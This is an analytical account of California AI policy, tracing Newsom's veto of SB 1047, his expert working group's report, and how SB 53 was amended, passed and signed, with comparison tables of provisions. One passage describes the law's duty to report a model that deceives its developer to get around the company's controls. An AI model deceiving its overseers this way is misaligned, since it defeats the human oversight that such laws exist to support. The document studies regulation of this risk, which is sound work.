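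**National ambitions** are the hardest explanation to test, because they can account for almost anything Newsom did. If they explain both the veto and his later return to a vetoed idea, we don't learn much about either. Transformer argued that he could not risk alienating rich donors before a presidential campaign. But in September 2024 Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee, and KQED wrote that his own plans were presumably on hold. Signing a popular bill might also have helped him with voters. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft AI safety rules that revived the bill's "kill switch" idea. *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety* (Curi, 2026) connects his more outspoken stance to the next presidential race.

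Political cover from congressional Democrats doesn't explain why Newsom wanted to veto SB 1047, and he rejected their argument for leaving the matter to Congress.

Political scientist Thad Kousser suggested a simpler explanation to KQED. Hardly anyone in Sacramento could predict how SB 1047 would affect the industry, and many people were warning of damage, so "maybe the safer step is just vetoing". This fits Newsom's comment that the decision might depend on the last person to call him. The political risks in 2024 also seemed to favor a veto. If he signed the bill and companies left, people would quickly blame him, but if he vetoed it, the legislature could send him another one the next year.

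Newsom therefore seems most likely to have vetoed the bill mainly out of caution about the economy, and lobbying and friendships probably made the economic danger look larger to him. Several kinds of evidence could strengthen or overturn that judgement.

| Evidence | What it could show | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments that Newsom's office requested | Whether he wanted a better-designed bill or none at all | Wiener says his office got no input in time |
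| Staff advice on the bill | Whether doubts about policy came before the lobbying | No known published memo |
| Dates and content of his talks with Conway, Kinney, Pelosi and others | Whether his view changed after a particular conversation | Newsom described one backstage debate between two AI leaders; the rest is second-hand |
| Lobbying costs for each bill | How much opponents spent on SB 1047 | The state's reports give only totals |
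| His decision on a similar bill without the liability | Whether size thresholds were a serious obstacle for him | He signed SB 53 in 2025 |

The last item is the most informative. It suggests that Newsom could accept a law based on computing power if its duties were light enough. But it cannot separate all the explanations, because a governor might have made that choice either out of worry about the economy or to keep his donors happy.

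## The governor's expert group and the first draft of SB 53, October 2024 to July 2025

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars to lead the kind of study he had said the bill lacked. Fei-Fei Li co-directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and Jennifer Tour Chayes was the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court, ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The governor's office said the three would help develop "workable guardrails" for the technology.

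Li had opposed SB 1047 in *Fortune* less than two months earlier, so the bill's supporters had some reason to expect a report that favoured the industry. But the legislative tracking firm MultiState recalled in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) that when the first draft came out, it was surprised by how closely the draft's principles resembled the final version of the vetoed bill.

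### How the group worked

The three called themselves the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In December 2024 they promised a draft in the first quarter of 2025, a round of public comments, and a final report to the governor and the legislature by summer (*Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024)). They kept to this timetable.

Scholars from the leaders' institutions did much of the writing. Supporters of SB 1047 had some part in the work but did not lead it. The draft's outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both signed the best-known letter in favour of the bill.

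The governor's office announced the group's draft report on 18 March 2025 in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), and the group accepted comments until 8 April. It received more than 60, with academics, companies and nonprofits each sending at least a quarter. The group summarised the comments without naming anyone, so outsiders can't trace a change in the report to a particular company or advocate.

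Some commenters published their submissions, including the AI Alliance in its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, wanted protection for whistleblowers who reveal a danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law or company policy. They also argued that liability is compatible with innovation.

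The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June. Its most important addition since March was new evidence of risk, mostly from the companies' own documents. In February, Anthropic had warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards to keep it from helping people with basic technical training make weapons. In May it applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

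These findings concerned what models could do, not harm that anyone had suffered. They still made it harder to call the risks purely hypothetical, as SB 1047's congressional opponents had, because the warnings now came from developers with a commercial interest in reassuring people.

The group also strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on computing power, considered whistleblowers who are not employees, and acknowledged that the First Amendment limits what the state can force companies to publish. Some commenters objected to its comparisons with tobacco and oil companies, which had hidden what they knew about their products. They pointed out that AI companies already published safety documents voluntarily. The group kept the comparisons but wrote that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

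### What the report recommended

Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify," meaning that the state should draw on what developers know about their own systems but make sure others can check the developers' claims.

Newsom had asked for an empirical basis, which the report interpreted broadly. It said that policymakers could rely on simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. It pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. It also recommended rules that would produce evidence where it was missing.

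**Transparency.** The report called for developers to publish more about how they obtain data, manage risks, secure their models and test them before release, and about how people use the models afterwards. It cited an index of 14 major developers in which the average score for openness about reducing risks was 31%. The report argued that disclosure would cost companies little because they already collect most of this information. Critics call disclosure without consequences "transparency washing". The report acknowledged that publication alone doesn't compensate anyone or prevent harm, but said public documents at least allow journalists, researchers and officials to act.

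**Third-party assessment.** Outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff, and they can be independent of it. But many companies' terms of service let them ban researchers who look for safety flaws. The report therefore supported a legal safe harbour for such researchers. It also described third-party audits favourably, but did not clearly recommend that the state require them.

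Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report illegal acts. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. The report suggested that lawmakers consider covering such cases. It noted that including contractors would improve accountability but cost companies more.

The expert group's report proposed a system for reporting AI incidents, modeled on the reporting of side effects in medicine and near misses in aviation. Developers would have to report certain incidents, while users could report them voluntarily. The report advised starting with a short, precise list of incidents to report, because in other fields large numbers of trivial reports had hidden the important ones.

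The report partly agreed with Newsom's veto message about which developers a law should cover. It said computing power can be measured before training begins but is a poor guide to risk, so it should serve only as a first filter, if at all. The report also advised against general measures of company size, since a small firm can build an influential model, as China's DeepSeek had shown. It said regulators should be able to replace the measure as well as update the threshold number.

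None of the report's eight key principles calls for liability for harm, a shutdown capability or identity checks on cloud customers. Singer and Phillips-Robins write that these were the three features of SB 1047 that had drawn criticism. Singer was a lead writer of the report.

### The small bill

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 without waiting for the group. By late March the bill had two parts, CalCompute and whistleblower protection. Even Zoe Lofgren had supported both in 2024.

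The whistleblower rules covered companies that had trained a model with at least $100 million of computing power. Employees could report a "critical risk" to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible colleagues. The bill defined a critical risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, cyberattacks, crimes by a model or loss of control. Companies would also have to provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

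SB 53's sponsors were Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm, though Nathan Calvin, the center's policy lawyer in 2024, was now Encode's general counsel. The sponsors argued that dangerous conduct might be legal in a nearly unregulated industry, leaving employees who reported it unprotected.

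The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the April hearing, lists 16 supporters and no opponents. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 28 May. MultiState reported that some AI safety advocates were disappointed that the bill included no reporting or auditing duties, and that many people were waiting for the governor's group.

Starting with a small bill gave Wiener a tactical advantage, whether or not he planned it. When the final report appeared, his bill had already passed one house and he could add new provisions to it. The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it 12–0 on 1 July, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a week before he added the transparency rules.

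### The fight over a federal moratorium

That summer Congress came close to stopping states from enforcing most laws specific to AI for ten years, which would have made the work on SB 53 pointless. The moratorium was part of President Trump's budget bill.

Newsom's office released the experts' report under the headline *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), which made a technical study part of a fight with the president. But the threatened laws listed in the announcement dealt with AI-generated child pornography, deepfakes and robocall scams. Catastrophic risk wasn't on the list, probably because the other subjects made the moratorium easier to attack.

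Encode campaigned against the moratorium while sponsoring SB 53. Encode AI (2025) says that it led five open letters in six weeks, representing more than 150 organisations and 850 parents, and calls its role "instrumental". After a last-minute attempt at compromise failed, the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

The nearly unanimous vote is poor evidence of who persuaded the senators, because once the compromise had collapsed, they had little to gain by voting for a provision that was going to lose. The letters may have helped make the provision unpopular before then, but Encode had an interest in taking credit, and governors and state legislators had their own reasons to defend their powers.

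The vote's most direct effect on the case for a California law was to remove the danger that the state would pass rules it couldn't enforce. Wiener amended SB 53 one week later. He must have started drafting before the vote, since the new text was long and drew on a report only three weeks old, but he could now present it as a follow-up to the Senate's decision. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his office's announcement, presented it that way.

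The argument that California should wait for the federal government had also weakened. President Biden's executive order on AI, which OpenAI had cited in 2024, was no longer in force. Congress had since considered barring states from regulating AI for a decade, but it still had not passed a law on frontier models.

Companies now had more reason to worry about conflicting rules, which strengthened one argument against state laws. MultiState was tracking 1,071 AI bills across the 50 states that session, and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill with a different reporting deadline. The 99 senators had rejected one way of addressing this problem, but many of them may still have wanted a national standard. MultiState expected preemption to return, and it did in December 2025, through an executive order.

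### The transparency bill of July 2025

The amended bill, dated 8 July and announced the next day, applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The table compares its provisions with the group's advice, using the summary in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| SB 53 on 8 July 2025 | Advice of the working group | Match |
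|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety protocol covering tests, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal use of models | Publish more about safety and security practices | Close |
| With each new model, publish test results and the terms on which outsiders tested it | Publish the results and terms of testing before release | Very close |
| Report critical incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days; members of the public may also report | Mandatory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Close, but the group set no deadline |
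| Protect employees and some contractors who report catastrophic risks | Consider covering more than illegal acts, and more people than employees | Close, but protection for employees was already in the bill |
| From 2027, let the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covers | Let regulators change both the number and the measure | Close |
| Describe any use of third-party assessors | Encourage independent assessment and protect the researchers who do it | Weak |
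| Plan CalCompute | None | None |

Two details are good evidence that the drafters worked from the report. The report recommended telling the public how much access outside testers had, whether they were independent and whether the developer restricted what they could disclose, and the bill required all three disclosures. The report also listed three practical questions about any threshold: how early a developer can know that it is covered, how easy the measurement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The bill directed the Attorney General to consider the same questions.

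Other parts came from earlier proposals. Anthropic had requested the 15-day reporting deadline, but Wiener refused it in 2024. The safety protocol provisions combined the disclosure in Wiener's 2023 outline with Anthropic's proposal to give companies freedom over what their protocols contain.

On social media, Wiener summarised another change from SB 1047 as "No liability." The group had not advised against liability, so that decision can't be attributed to its report. Developers could still face civil penalties for breaking the bill's own rules, though the July text left the amounts blank.

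The July text of SB 53 was lighter than SB 1047. Suppose a company found that its new model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and that its safeguards didn't fully work. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release if the remaining risk was unreasonable. SB 53 would have allowed it as long as the company published the test results, explained its reasoning and followed its own protocol. The public and the Attorney General would know about the danger, but the bill itself gave nobody the power to stop the release on those grounds.

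The privacy committee approved the bill 9–0 on 16 July after Wiener agreed to strengthen it. Developers would have to disclose the capability levels at which they take extra precautions, and whether they could shut down models under their control. They would have 24 hours to alert law enforcement to an incident that posed an imminent threat. From 2030 they would also need annual third-party audits, but the final bill did not include this requirement.

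The committee presented the audits as the working group's recommendation, which slightly overstates what the group's report said. It also limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, citing the group's doubts about relying on computing power alone. But the group had also warned against general measures of company size. Anthropic's recent use of the same revenue figure, which the committee acknowledged, and the committee's wish to spare startups explain the change better than the report does.

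Business groups were already divided over SB 53. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had said SB 1047 could not be fixed, but they said they would drop their opposition to SB 53 if Wiener amended it.

### Inside pressure, delay or shared facts?

The working group fits the definition of inside pressure in one respect, since its leaders gave technical advice to a governor who had chosen them. The report did not call for liability, which would be consistent with Li wanting to protect the industry from heavy obligations. But it also supported whistleblowers, incident reports and outside checks, and nobody has shown that she or anyone else privately steered it towards a company's position.

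Influence may have run mainly from the governor to the legislature. Wiener said he had received no input from Newsom's office on SB 1047. He now had a detailed public statement of what the governor's experts considered reasonable, and it would be awkward for Newsom to veto a bill that followed it. In the statement Newsom's office released when he signed SB 53, Wiener thanked him for convening the group and for "working with us to refine the legislation". This suggests that the two sides also negotiated directly, but it doesn't show when they began or who asked for what.

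Some evidence suggests that the group was meant to delay legislation. Newsom announced it together with the veto, its work took almost nine months, and California had no frontier safety law in the meantime. But the group met its deadlines and published advice that Wiener could use, early enough for the legislature to act that year. Newsom did not ignore the advice, though he could have. He may also have wanted only to postpone the issue in 2024, then found a law more attractive once he was fighting Trump over state powers.

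The expert group established some shared facts but did not settle the underlying dispute. Wiener, the committee's staff and Newsom all relied on its report, and companies could hardly dismiss risk assessments they had published themselves. But the report acknowledged that some specialists expected severe risks within months and others only in decades, and commenters still disagreed about computing thresholds.

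The politicians came to agree more on which measures were acceptable than on the danger. MultiState wrote that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener, which seems to me the most convincing account. He already had most of the ideas, but in 2024 he had no reliable sign of which ones Newsom would accept. Li's support made that sign more useful because she had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047. At the signing of SB 53, she, Cuéllar and Chayes said that the bill "moves us towards" the principles in their report. This was less than a full endorsement, but it put her on record in favour of the bill's direction.

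## How SB 53 was amended, passed and signed

SB 53 was stricter in July 2025 than when Newsom signed it two months later. The version that the Assembly privacy committee approved on 16 July required yearly audits from 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million and protected some contractors who reported dangers. Two rounds of amendments, one in the Appropriations Committee and one on the Assembly floor, removed all three provisions.

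### The amendments of 29 August and 5 September

The Appropriations Committee released SB 53 from its suspense file on 29 August. The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that this first round of amendments removed the audits. It also raised the revenue above which a company counted as a large developer from $100 million a year to $500 million.

The cost to the state probably doesn't explain the loss of the audits. Developers would have hired the auditors themselves, and the Attorney General would only have received summaries. The committee kept CalCompute, even though state officials expected the planning alone to cost about $2.5 million, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). (The legislature would have to fund that separately.)

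One change over the summer made the bill stricter by lowering its threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, had earlier asked Wiener at a hearing where he got the figure of 100, said it seemed like a lot and suggested that they continue the conversation. San Francisco Public Press dates the change to 5 September, but the lower figure was already in the text by then. Her public question, followed by a change in the direction she wanted, is fairly good evidence that she influenced the bill.

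The 5 September rewrite changed much more. The table compares the final law with the provisions that the two rounds of amendments replaced, based on the list in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) and the bill's text.

| Subject | Before the late amendments | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Yearly from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
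| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| A model reaching a dangerous capability for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and some contractors | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
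| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Frontier developers below the revenue line | No duties | Basic duties |

The rewrite also renamed the safety protocol a "frontier AI framework" and no longer required companies to describe their tests "in specific detail". It deleted a provision, which Wiener had agreed to in July, that companies disclose whether they could promptly shut down the models they controlled. That provision was all that remained of SB 1047's full shutdown requirement.

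The change on stolen model weights is the hardest to defend. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a model could train its safeguards away. A report made after such a theft has injured someone comes too late to prevent that injury. The theft of a frontier model is also hardly trivial, so Wiener would have had a weak case if he had argued that a short list of incidents keeps trivial reports out, as the governor's experts had advised.

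SB 53's whistleblower protections were limited, though some critics overstated the limits. The law protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the employee turns out to be wrong. It also protects reports that the company has broken SB 53 itself, whether or not anyone was hurt. A later San Francisco Public Press article described the protections too narrowly, reporting that they apply only after harm has occurred, except when employees correctly predict a catastrophe. Employees outside the safety roles can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

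Contractors lost more protection than employees. The privacy committee's analysis noted that the bill would not protect outside auditors or red-teamers, who are hired to attack a company's models in search of flaws. These people may be among the first to see a dangerous capability. An employee outside the safety roles who sees something dangerous but legal also has less protection than under the July text.

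Some of the September changes added duties. Companies that train frontier models but earn less than $500 million now had to publish basic information and report incidents. The biggest developers had to review their frameworks every year. Wiener told the committee that the whistleblower rules would also let an employee of a frontier developer report a danger from a model below the computing threshold.

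### Who took part in the negotiations

Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had provided technical assistance and Wiener had talked with TechNet. Politico had reported in July that Wiener wrote to several AI companies asking for suggestions.

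The governor's role is better documented than his role in 2024. At a hearing on 11 September, which CalMatters transcribed, Wiener said he had worked intensively with stakeholders "including the administration" before amending the bill. Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, said the last amendments resulted from negotiations with the administration and stakeholders. Both men wanted the bill to pass and had some reason to publicize the governor's involvement, but they made these statements in public, and his staff could easily have denied them.

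Nobody has established who asked for which change. Wiener told San Francisco Public Press in an interview on 17 September that he couldn't recall many of the details, and his office wrote that it was "unable to answer these questions". The outlet then requested legislative records, and the Senate Rules Committee released only the letters that organisations had sent to other committees. It withheld any direct communications with Wiener and his staff under an exemption that allows withholding but doesn't require it.

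According to San Francisco Public Press, the letters show that opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower protections, which the September text cut back. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the outlet that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing trade secrets. He defended the compromise and said the sponsors took that concern seriously. His account is more convincing than a lobbyist's claim of credit would be, because Encode sponsored the bill. But he named no company, and the letters don't show what anyone said in private.

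There is even less evidence about who had the audits removed. Companies had an obvious interest in removing them, but a governor who wanted a lighter bill might have had one too, and both were in the talks.

### What the signed law requires of one developer

Suppose a company had $2 billion in revenue last year and has begun training a model that will take 3 × 10^26 operations. The company is a frontier developer because the model will exceed 10^26 operations, and a large one because its revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, is over $500 million. It can't avoid the computing threshold by splitting the work into stages, since the law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run.

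The company must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, how it uses outside assessors and how it responds to incidents. The company chooses its own methods and thresholds, but it must follow them. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

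Companies often use a new model internally before they release it. During that time, this company would have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

When a developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date and the languages the model supports. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets or information whose disclosure would endanger security if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. The law gives officials no general right to read the redacted passages, unlike SB 1047, which would have given the Attorney General access.

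If the released model gave someone expert help with a chemical weapon that injured 60 people, the company would have 15 days after discovering the incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident still put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

The company would also have to report when a model deceived it to get around the company's controls, if the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it wouldn't count. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, called this duty a world first.

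If the company hid either incident, the Attorney General could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation was. The penalty is for failing to report, lying or breaking the company's own framework, not for the injuries. San Francisco Public Press misread the law when it divided that sum by 50 victims and got $20,000 per life. Victims could still sue under ordinary liability law, which SB 53 does not change.

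Even so, the $1 million penalty is small, at 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could face it. Nolan (2025) reported in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called SB 53 a step forward but considered its penalties relatively weak. Bad publicity or evidence that victims could use in court may deter companies this large more than the fine does.

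A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue faces much lighter requirements. It must publish the basic part of the transparency report, report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. But civil penalties apply only to large developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller one that ignores its publishing and reporting duties, though employees could still sue it for retaliation.

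### Companies and trade groups

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the rewrite and four days before the Assembly's vote. The company had already helped with the text in private, and its endorsement added outside pressure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the bill would make companies be open about how they measure catastrophic risks, as Anthropic already was. He thought the bill could go further.

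Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill, since the law mostly required what the company was already doing. In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic argued that without the law, developers would face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This argument is reasonable and can be sincere even though Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want the law, which stops rivals from saving money by disclosing less.

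OpenAI never endorsed the bill. On 11 August its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom instead of Wiener. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), as the letter was titled, didn't mention SB 53 by name. Lehane asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state rules if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He wanted to avoid duplicate rules and warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, which critics blame for delaying construction.

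Lehane had a good point about testing for national security risks, which requires expertise and secret information that a state doesn't have. But a company that signs an agreement may not keep it. According to Wiener's office, companies make their European disclosures privately to a government agency, so accepting those instead would have removed SB 53's public disclosures.

The final law gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted. For incident reporting only, the Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal standard in place of California's if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter. European rules don't qualify. A company that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it also breaks California law.

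The order of events is consistent with OpenAI having influenced the bill. Politico, in a story KQED linked to, said the September amendments had "apparent input from OpenAI, others". But many companies wanted the state to align its rules with federal ones, and Newsom may have wanted this too. After he signed, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government".

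Accounts of Meta's position conflict. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* counted Meta and OpenAI among SB 53's largest and most vocal opponents, while KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that other developers "got behind" the bill this time and quoted Meta calling the law a positive step. Neither Meta nor OpenAI registered opposition with the privacy committee. At the September hearing, the committee's Republican vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position, and Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them.

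Meta made that friendly comment only after Newsom had signed the bill. It had earlier launched a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited money on elections, to resist AI regulation. Large companies could also let their trade associations oppose the bill publicly. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress, whose members include some of these companies, asked Newsom for a veto.

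All nine registered opponents were business associations. Four of them, including CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA, said they would drop their opposition if Wiener made further changes. Over 50 organisations had registered support, including labour groups and the University of California. In late September, more than 20 technology and youth safety groups wrote to Newsom asking him to sign.

In a joint letter, CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA thanked Wiener for his amendments but objected to most of the remaining provisions. They complained that the bill excluded small developers whose models might be dangerous, citing the expert report's warning about measures of company size. They also objected to a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error", but that is the maximum, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. Their request for 60 days to correct mistakes was more reasonable,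 at least for late or incomplete documents, but would make little sense for a concealed incident.

Andreessen Horowitz had the opposite worry about small companies. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that SB 53 took some account of startups but said it could still squeeze them out and entrench the biggest firms. He thought the greatest danger was the precedent, which might lead 50 states to write 50 sets of rules. Woodside called the concern about startups overblown, because training a covered model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. He was right about the law's direct burden on startups, but he didn't address the concern about other states.

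The opponents therefore disagreed about whether SB 53 required too little or too much of small companies. Wiener could not have written a bill that met both objections, but he could have satisfied both groups by dropping SB 53.

### Lobbying money and super PACs

GovTech described a "massive outpouring" of lobbying money late in the session but gave no total for SB 53, and one can't be calculated from the state's disclosure reports. Andreessen Horowitz's record spending in 2025 and Anthropic's first reported expenses suggest that both took California's legislature more seriously than before, but some of that money may have gone toward other AI bills legislators were considering that year, including ones on companion chatbots.

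The super PACs had far more money. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put millions of dollars into one called Leading the Future. A super PAC can make legislators worry about their next election, though it can't negotiate a clause. Any such effect on SB 53 is hard to see in the votes. It could have been greater on the text, where legislators and their staff could make concessions without anyone noticing.

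### OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode

In August 2025, while SB 53 was in the Assembly, OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from changing its corporate structure. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk on that question.

Calvin described the episode on X in October, after the bill became law. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a demand for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He said Encode had no communications with Musk to hand over, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics during the debate over SB 53.

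OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rejected this account. He wrote that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case without fully disclosing its funding, and that this raised legitimate questions about whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, but only suggested how to harmonise it with other rules.

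Questions about Musk's money were relevant to the lawsuit, but messages with legislators about a state bill are much harder to connect to it, which gives Calvin's complaint some weight. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, also criticised the company's conduct publicly. But an overly broad demand can come from aggressive lawyers as well as from a plan to frighten a bill's sponsor, and no public evidence settles OpenAI's motive.

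The subpoenas had no visible effect on the bill. Encode continued to campaign and to negotiate with the governor's staff, though as a small organisation it may have lost time and paid legal fees because of the subpoenas at the busiest point of the session. Other groups may have become more careful about criticising OpenAI, but this would be hard to detect.

### The votes

The 5 September rewrite changed the bill so much that it had to return to the privacy committee, which held a second hearing six days later. CalChamber's witness thanked Wiener for his work and referred members to her letter "in the interest of time". Dixon asked whether criminals would care about following the law. Wiener answered that developers could make their models harder to misuse, and Bauer-Kahan added that whistleblowers could reveal dangers that bad actors would hide. The committee passed the bill 12–1.

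The Assembly passed it the next day, by 59 votes to 7 in the final record. The Senate's analysis gives an early count of 45–7, and San Francisco Public Press reported 57–7. Assembly members can add votes after a roll call as long as this doesn't change the result, which probably explains why the total rose. On 13 September the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8, with three members absent, according to LegiScan.

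### Why Newsom signed

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, about two weeks before his deadline. He had hinted at his support a week earlier, in a public conversation with former President Bill Clinton. In 2024 he had waited until the day before his deadline to decide on SB 1047, so he seems to have found the decision on SB 53 easier.

Among his reasons for signing SB 53, Newsom most emphasised his own experts' report. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he called the report a "roadmap" for regulating frontier AI and wrote that the bill built on it.

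The report gave Newsom good reasons to sign some transparency law, but it doesn't explain SB 53's final text. Late amendments, made while his staff was in the negotiations, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and raised the revenue threshold. The experts had recommended neither change. The bargaining left the bill less strict in several places than his experts had advised.

The negotiations better explain why Newsom signed SB 53. Wiener said the governor's office had stayed out of the work on SB 1047 but joined in on SB 53. Sneha Revanur of Encode also said her group had worked with both Wiener and Newsom. Governors usually sign bills that their staff helped negotiate. The negotiations don't explain, however, why Newsom wanted a deal in 2025 and apparently not in 2024.

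The industry was divided, which made it easier for Newsom to sign SB 53. When trade groups asked for a veto, he could point to the endorsement of Anthropic, a frontier developer from San Francisco. Meta and OpenAI didn't publicly ask for a veto in September, which may also have helped. Their mild statements about the law came only after he signed it. The law also threatened the state's economy less than SB 1047 had, because the largest developers already published much of what SB 53 required.

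Newsom's conflict with the Trump administration gave him another reason to sign SB 53. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) noted that the administration and key Republicans wanted to pause state regulation of AI. Newsom's office presented SB 53 as filling a gap left by the federal government's "failure" to enact a sensible AI policy.

His signing message was more conciliatory. He wrote that the state should align its law with any federal standards that were at least as protective, so that companies would not face duplicate or conflicting rules. He praised the federal route for incident reports, the provision closest to OpenAI's request, as a step in that direction. The message reads more as reassurance to the industry than as defiance of Trump. It would also let him defend the law as a stopgap if Congress ever acted.

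Newsom's presidential ambitions could also help explain the signing. He called the law a "blueprint" beyond California, and a candidate could use it to show that he had regulated AI without driving companies away. But California governors talk this way even when they aren't seeking another office. People had also cited his ambitions to explain his veto of SB 1047, though the fight over the federal moratorium had since made state AI laws a way for Democrats to oppose Trump.

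I think the negotiated text best explains why Newsom signed this bill, while the experts' report and the fight with Washington help explain why he wanted a bill at all. If his office had recorded its requests, the record would show whether he insisted on removing the audits or would have signed the July version too.

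## Whether the defeat of SB 1047 made SB 53 possible

The table compares the version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature sent to Newsom in 2024 with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which he signed a year later.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Changed |
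| Safety duties | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Shrank |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down all models the developer controls | None | Vanished |
| Audits | Yearly independent audit from 2026 | None, but developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Vanished |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including incidents that only raise the risk of harm | Within 15 days, mostly after harm; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Shrank |
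| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks | Employees who work on these risks | Shrank |
| Liability | The Attorney General could sue for damages, including punitive damages | None beyond ordinary law | Vanished |
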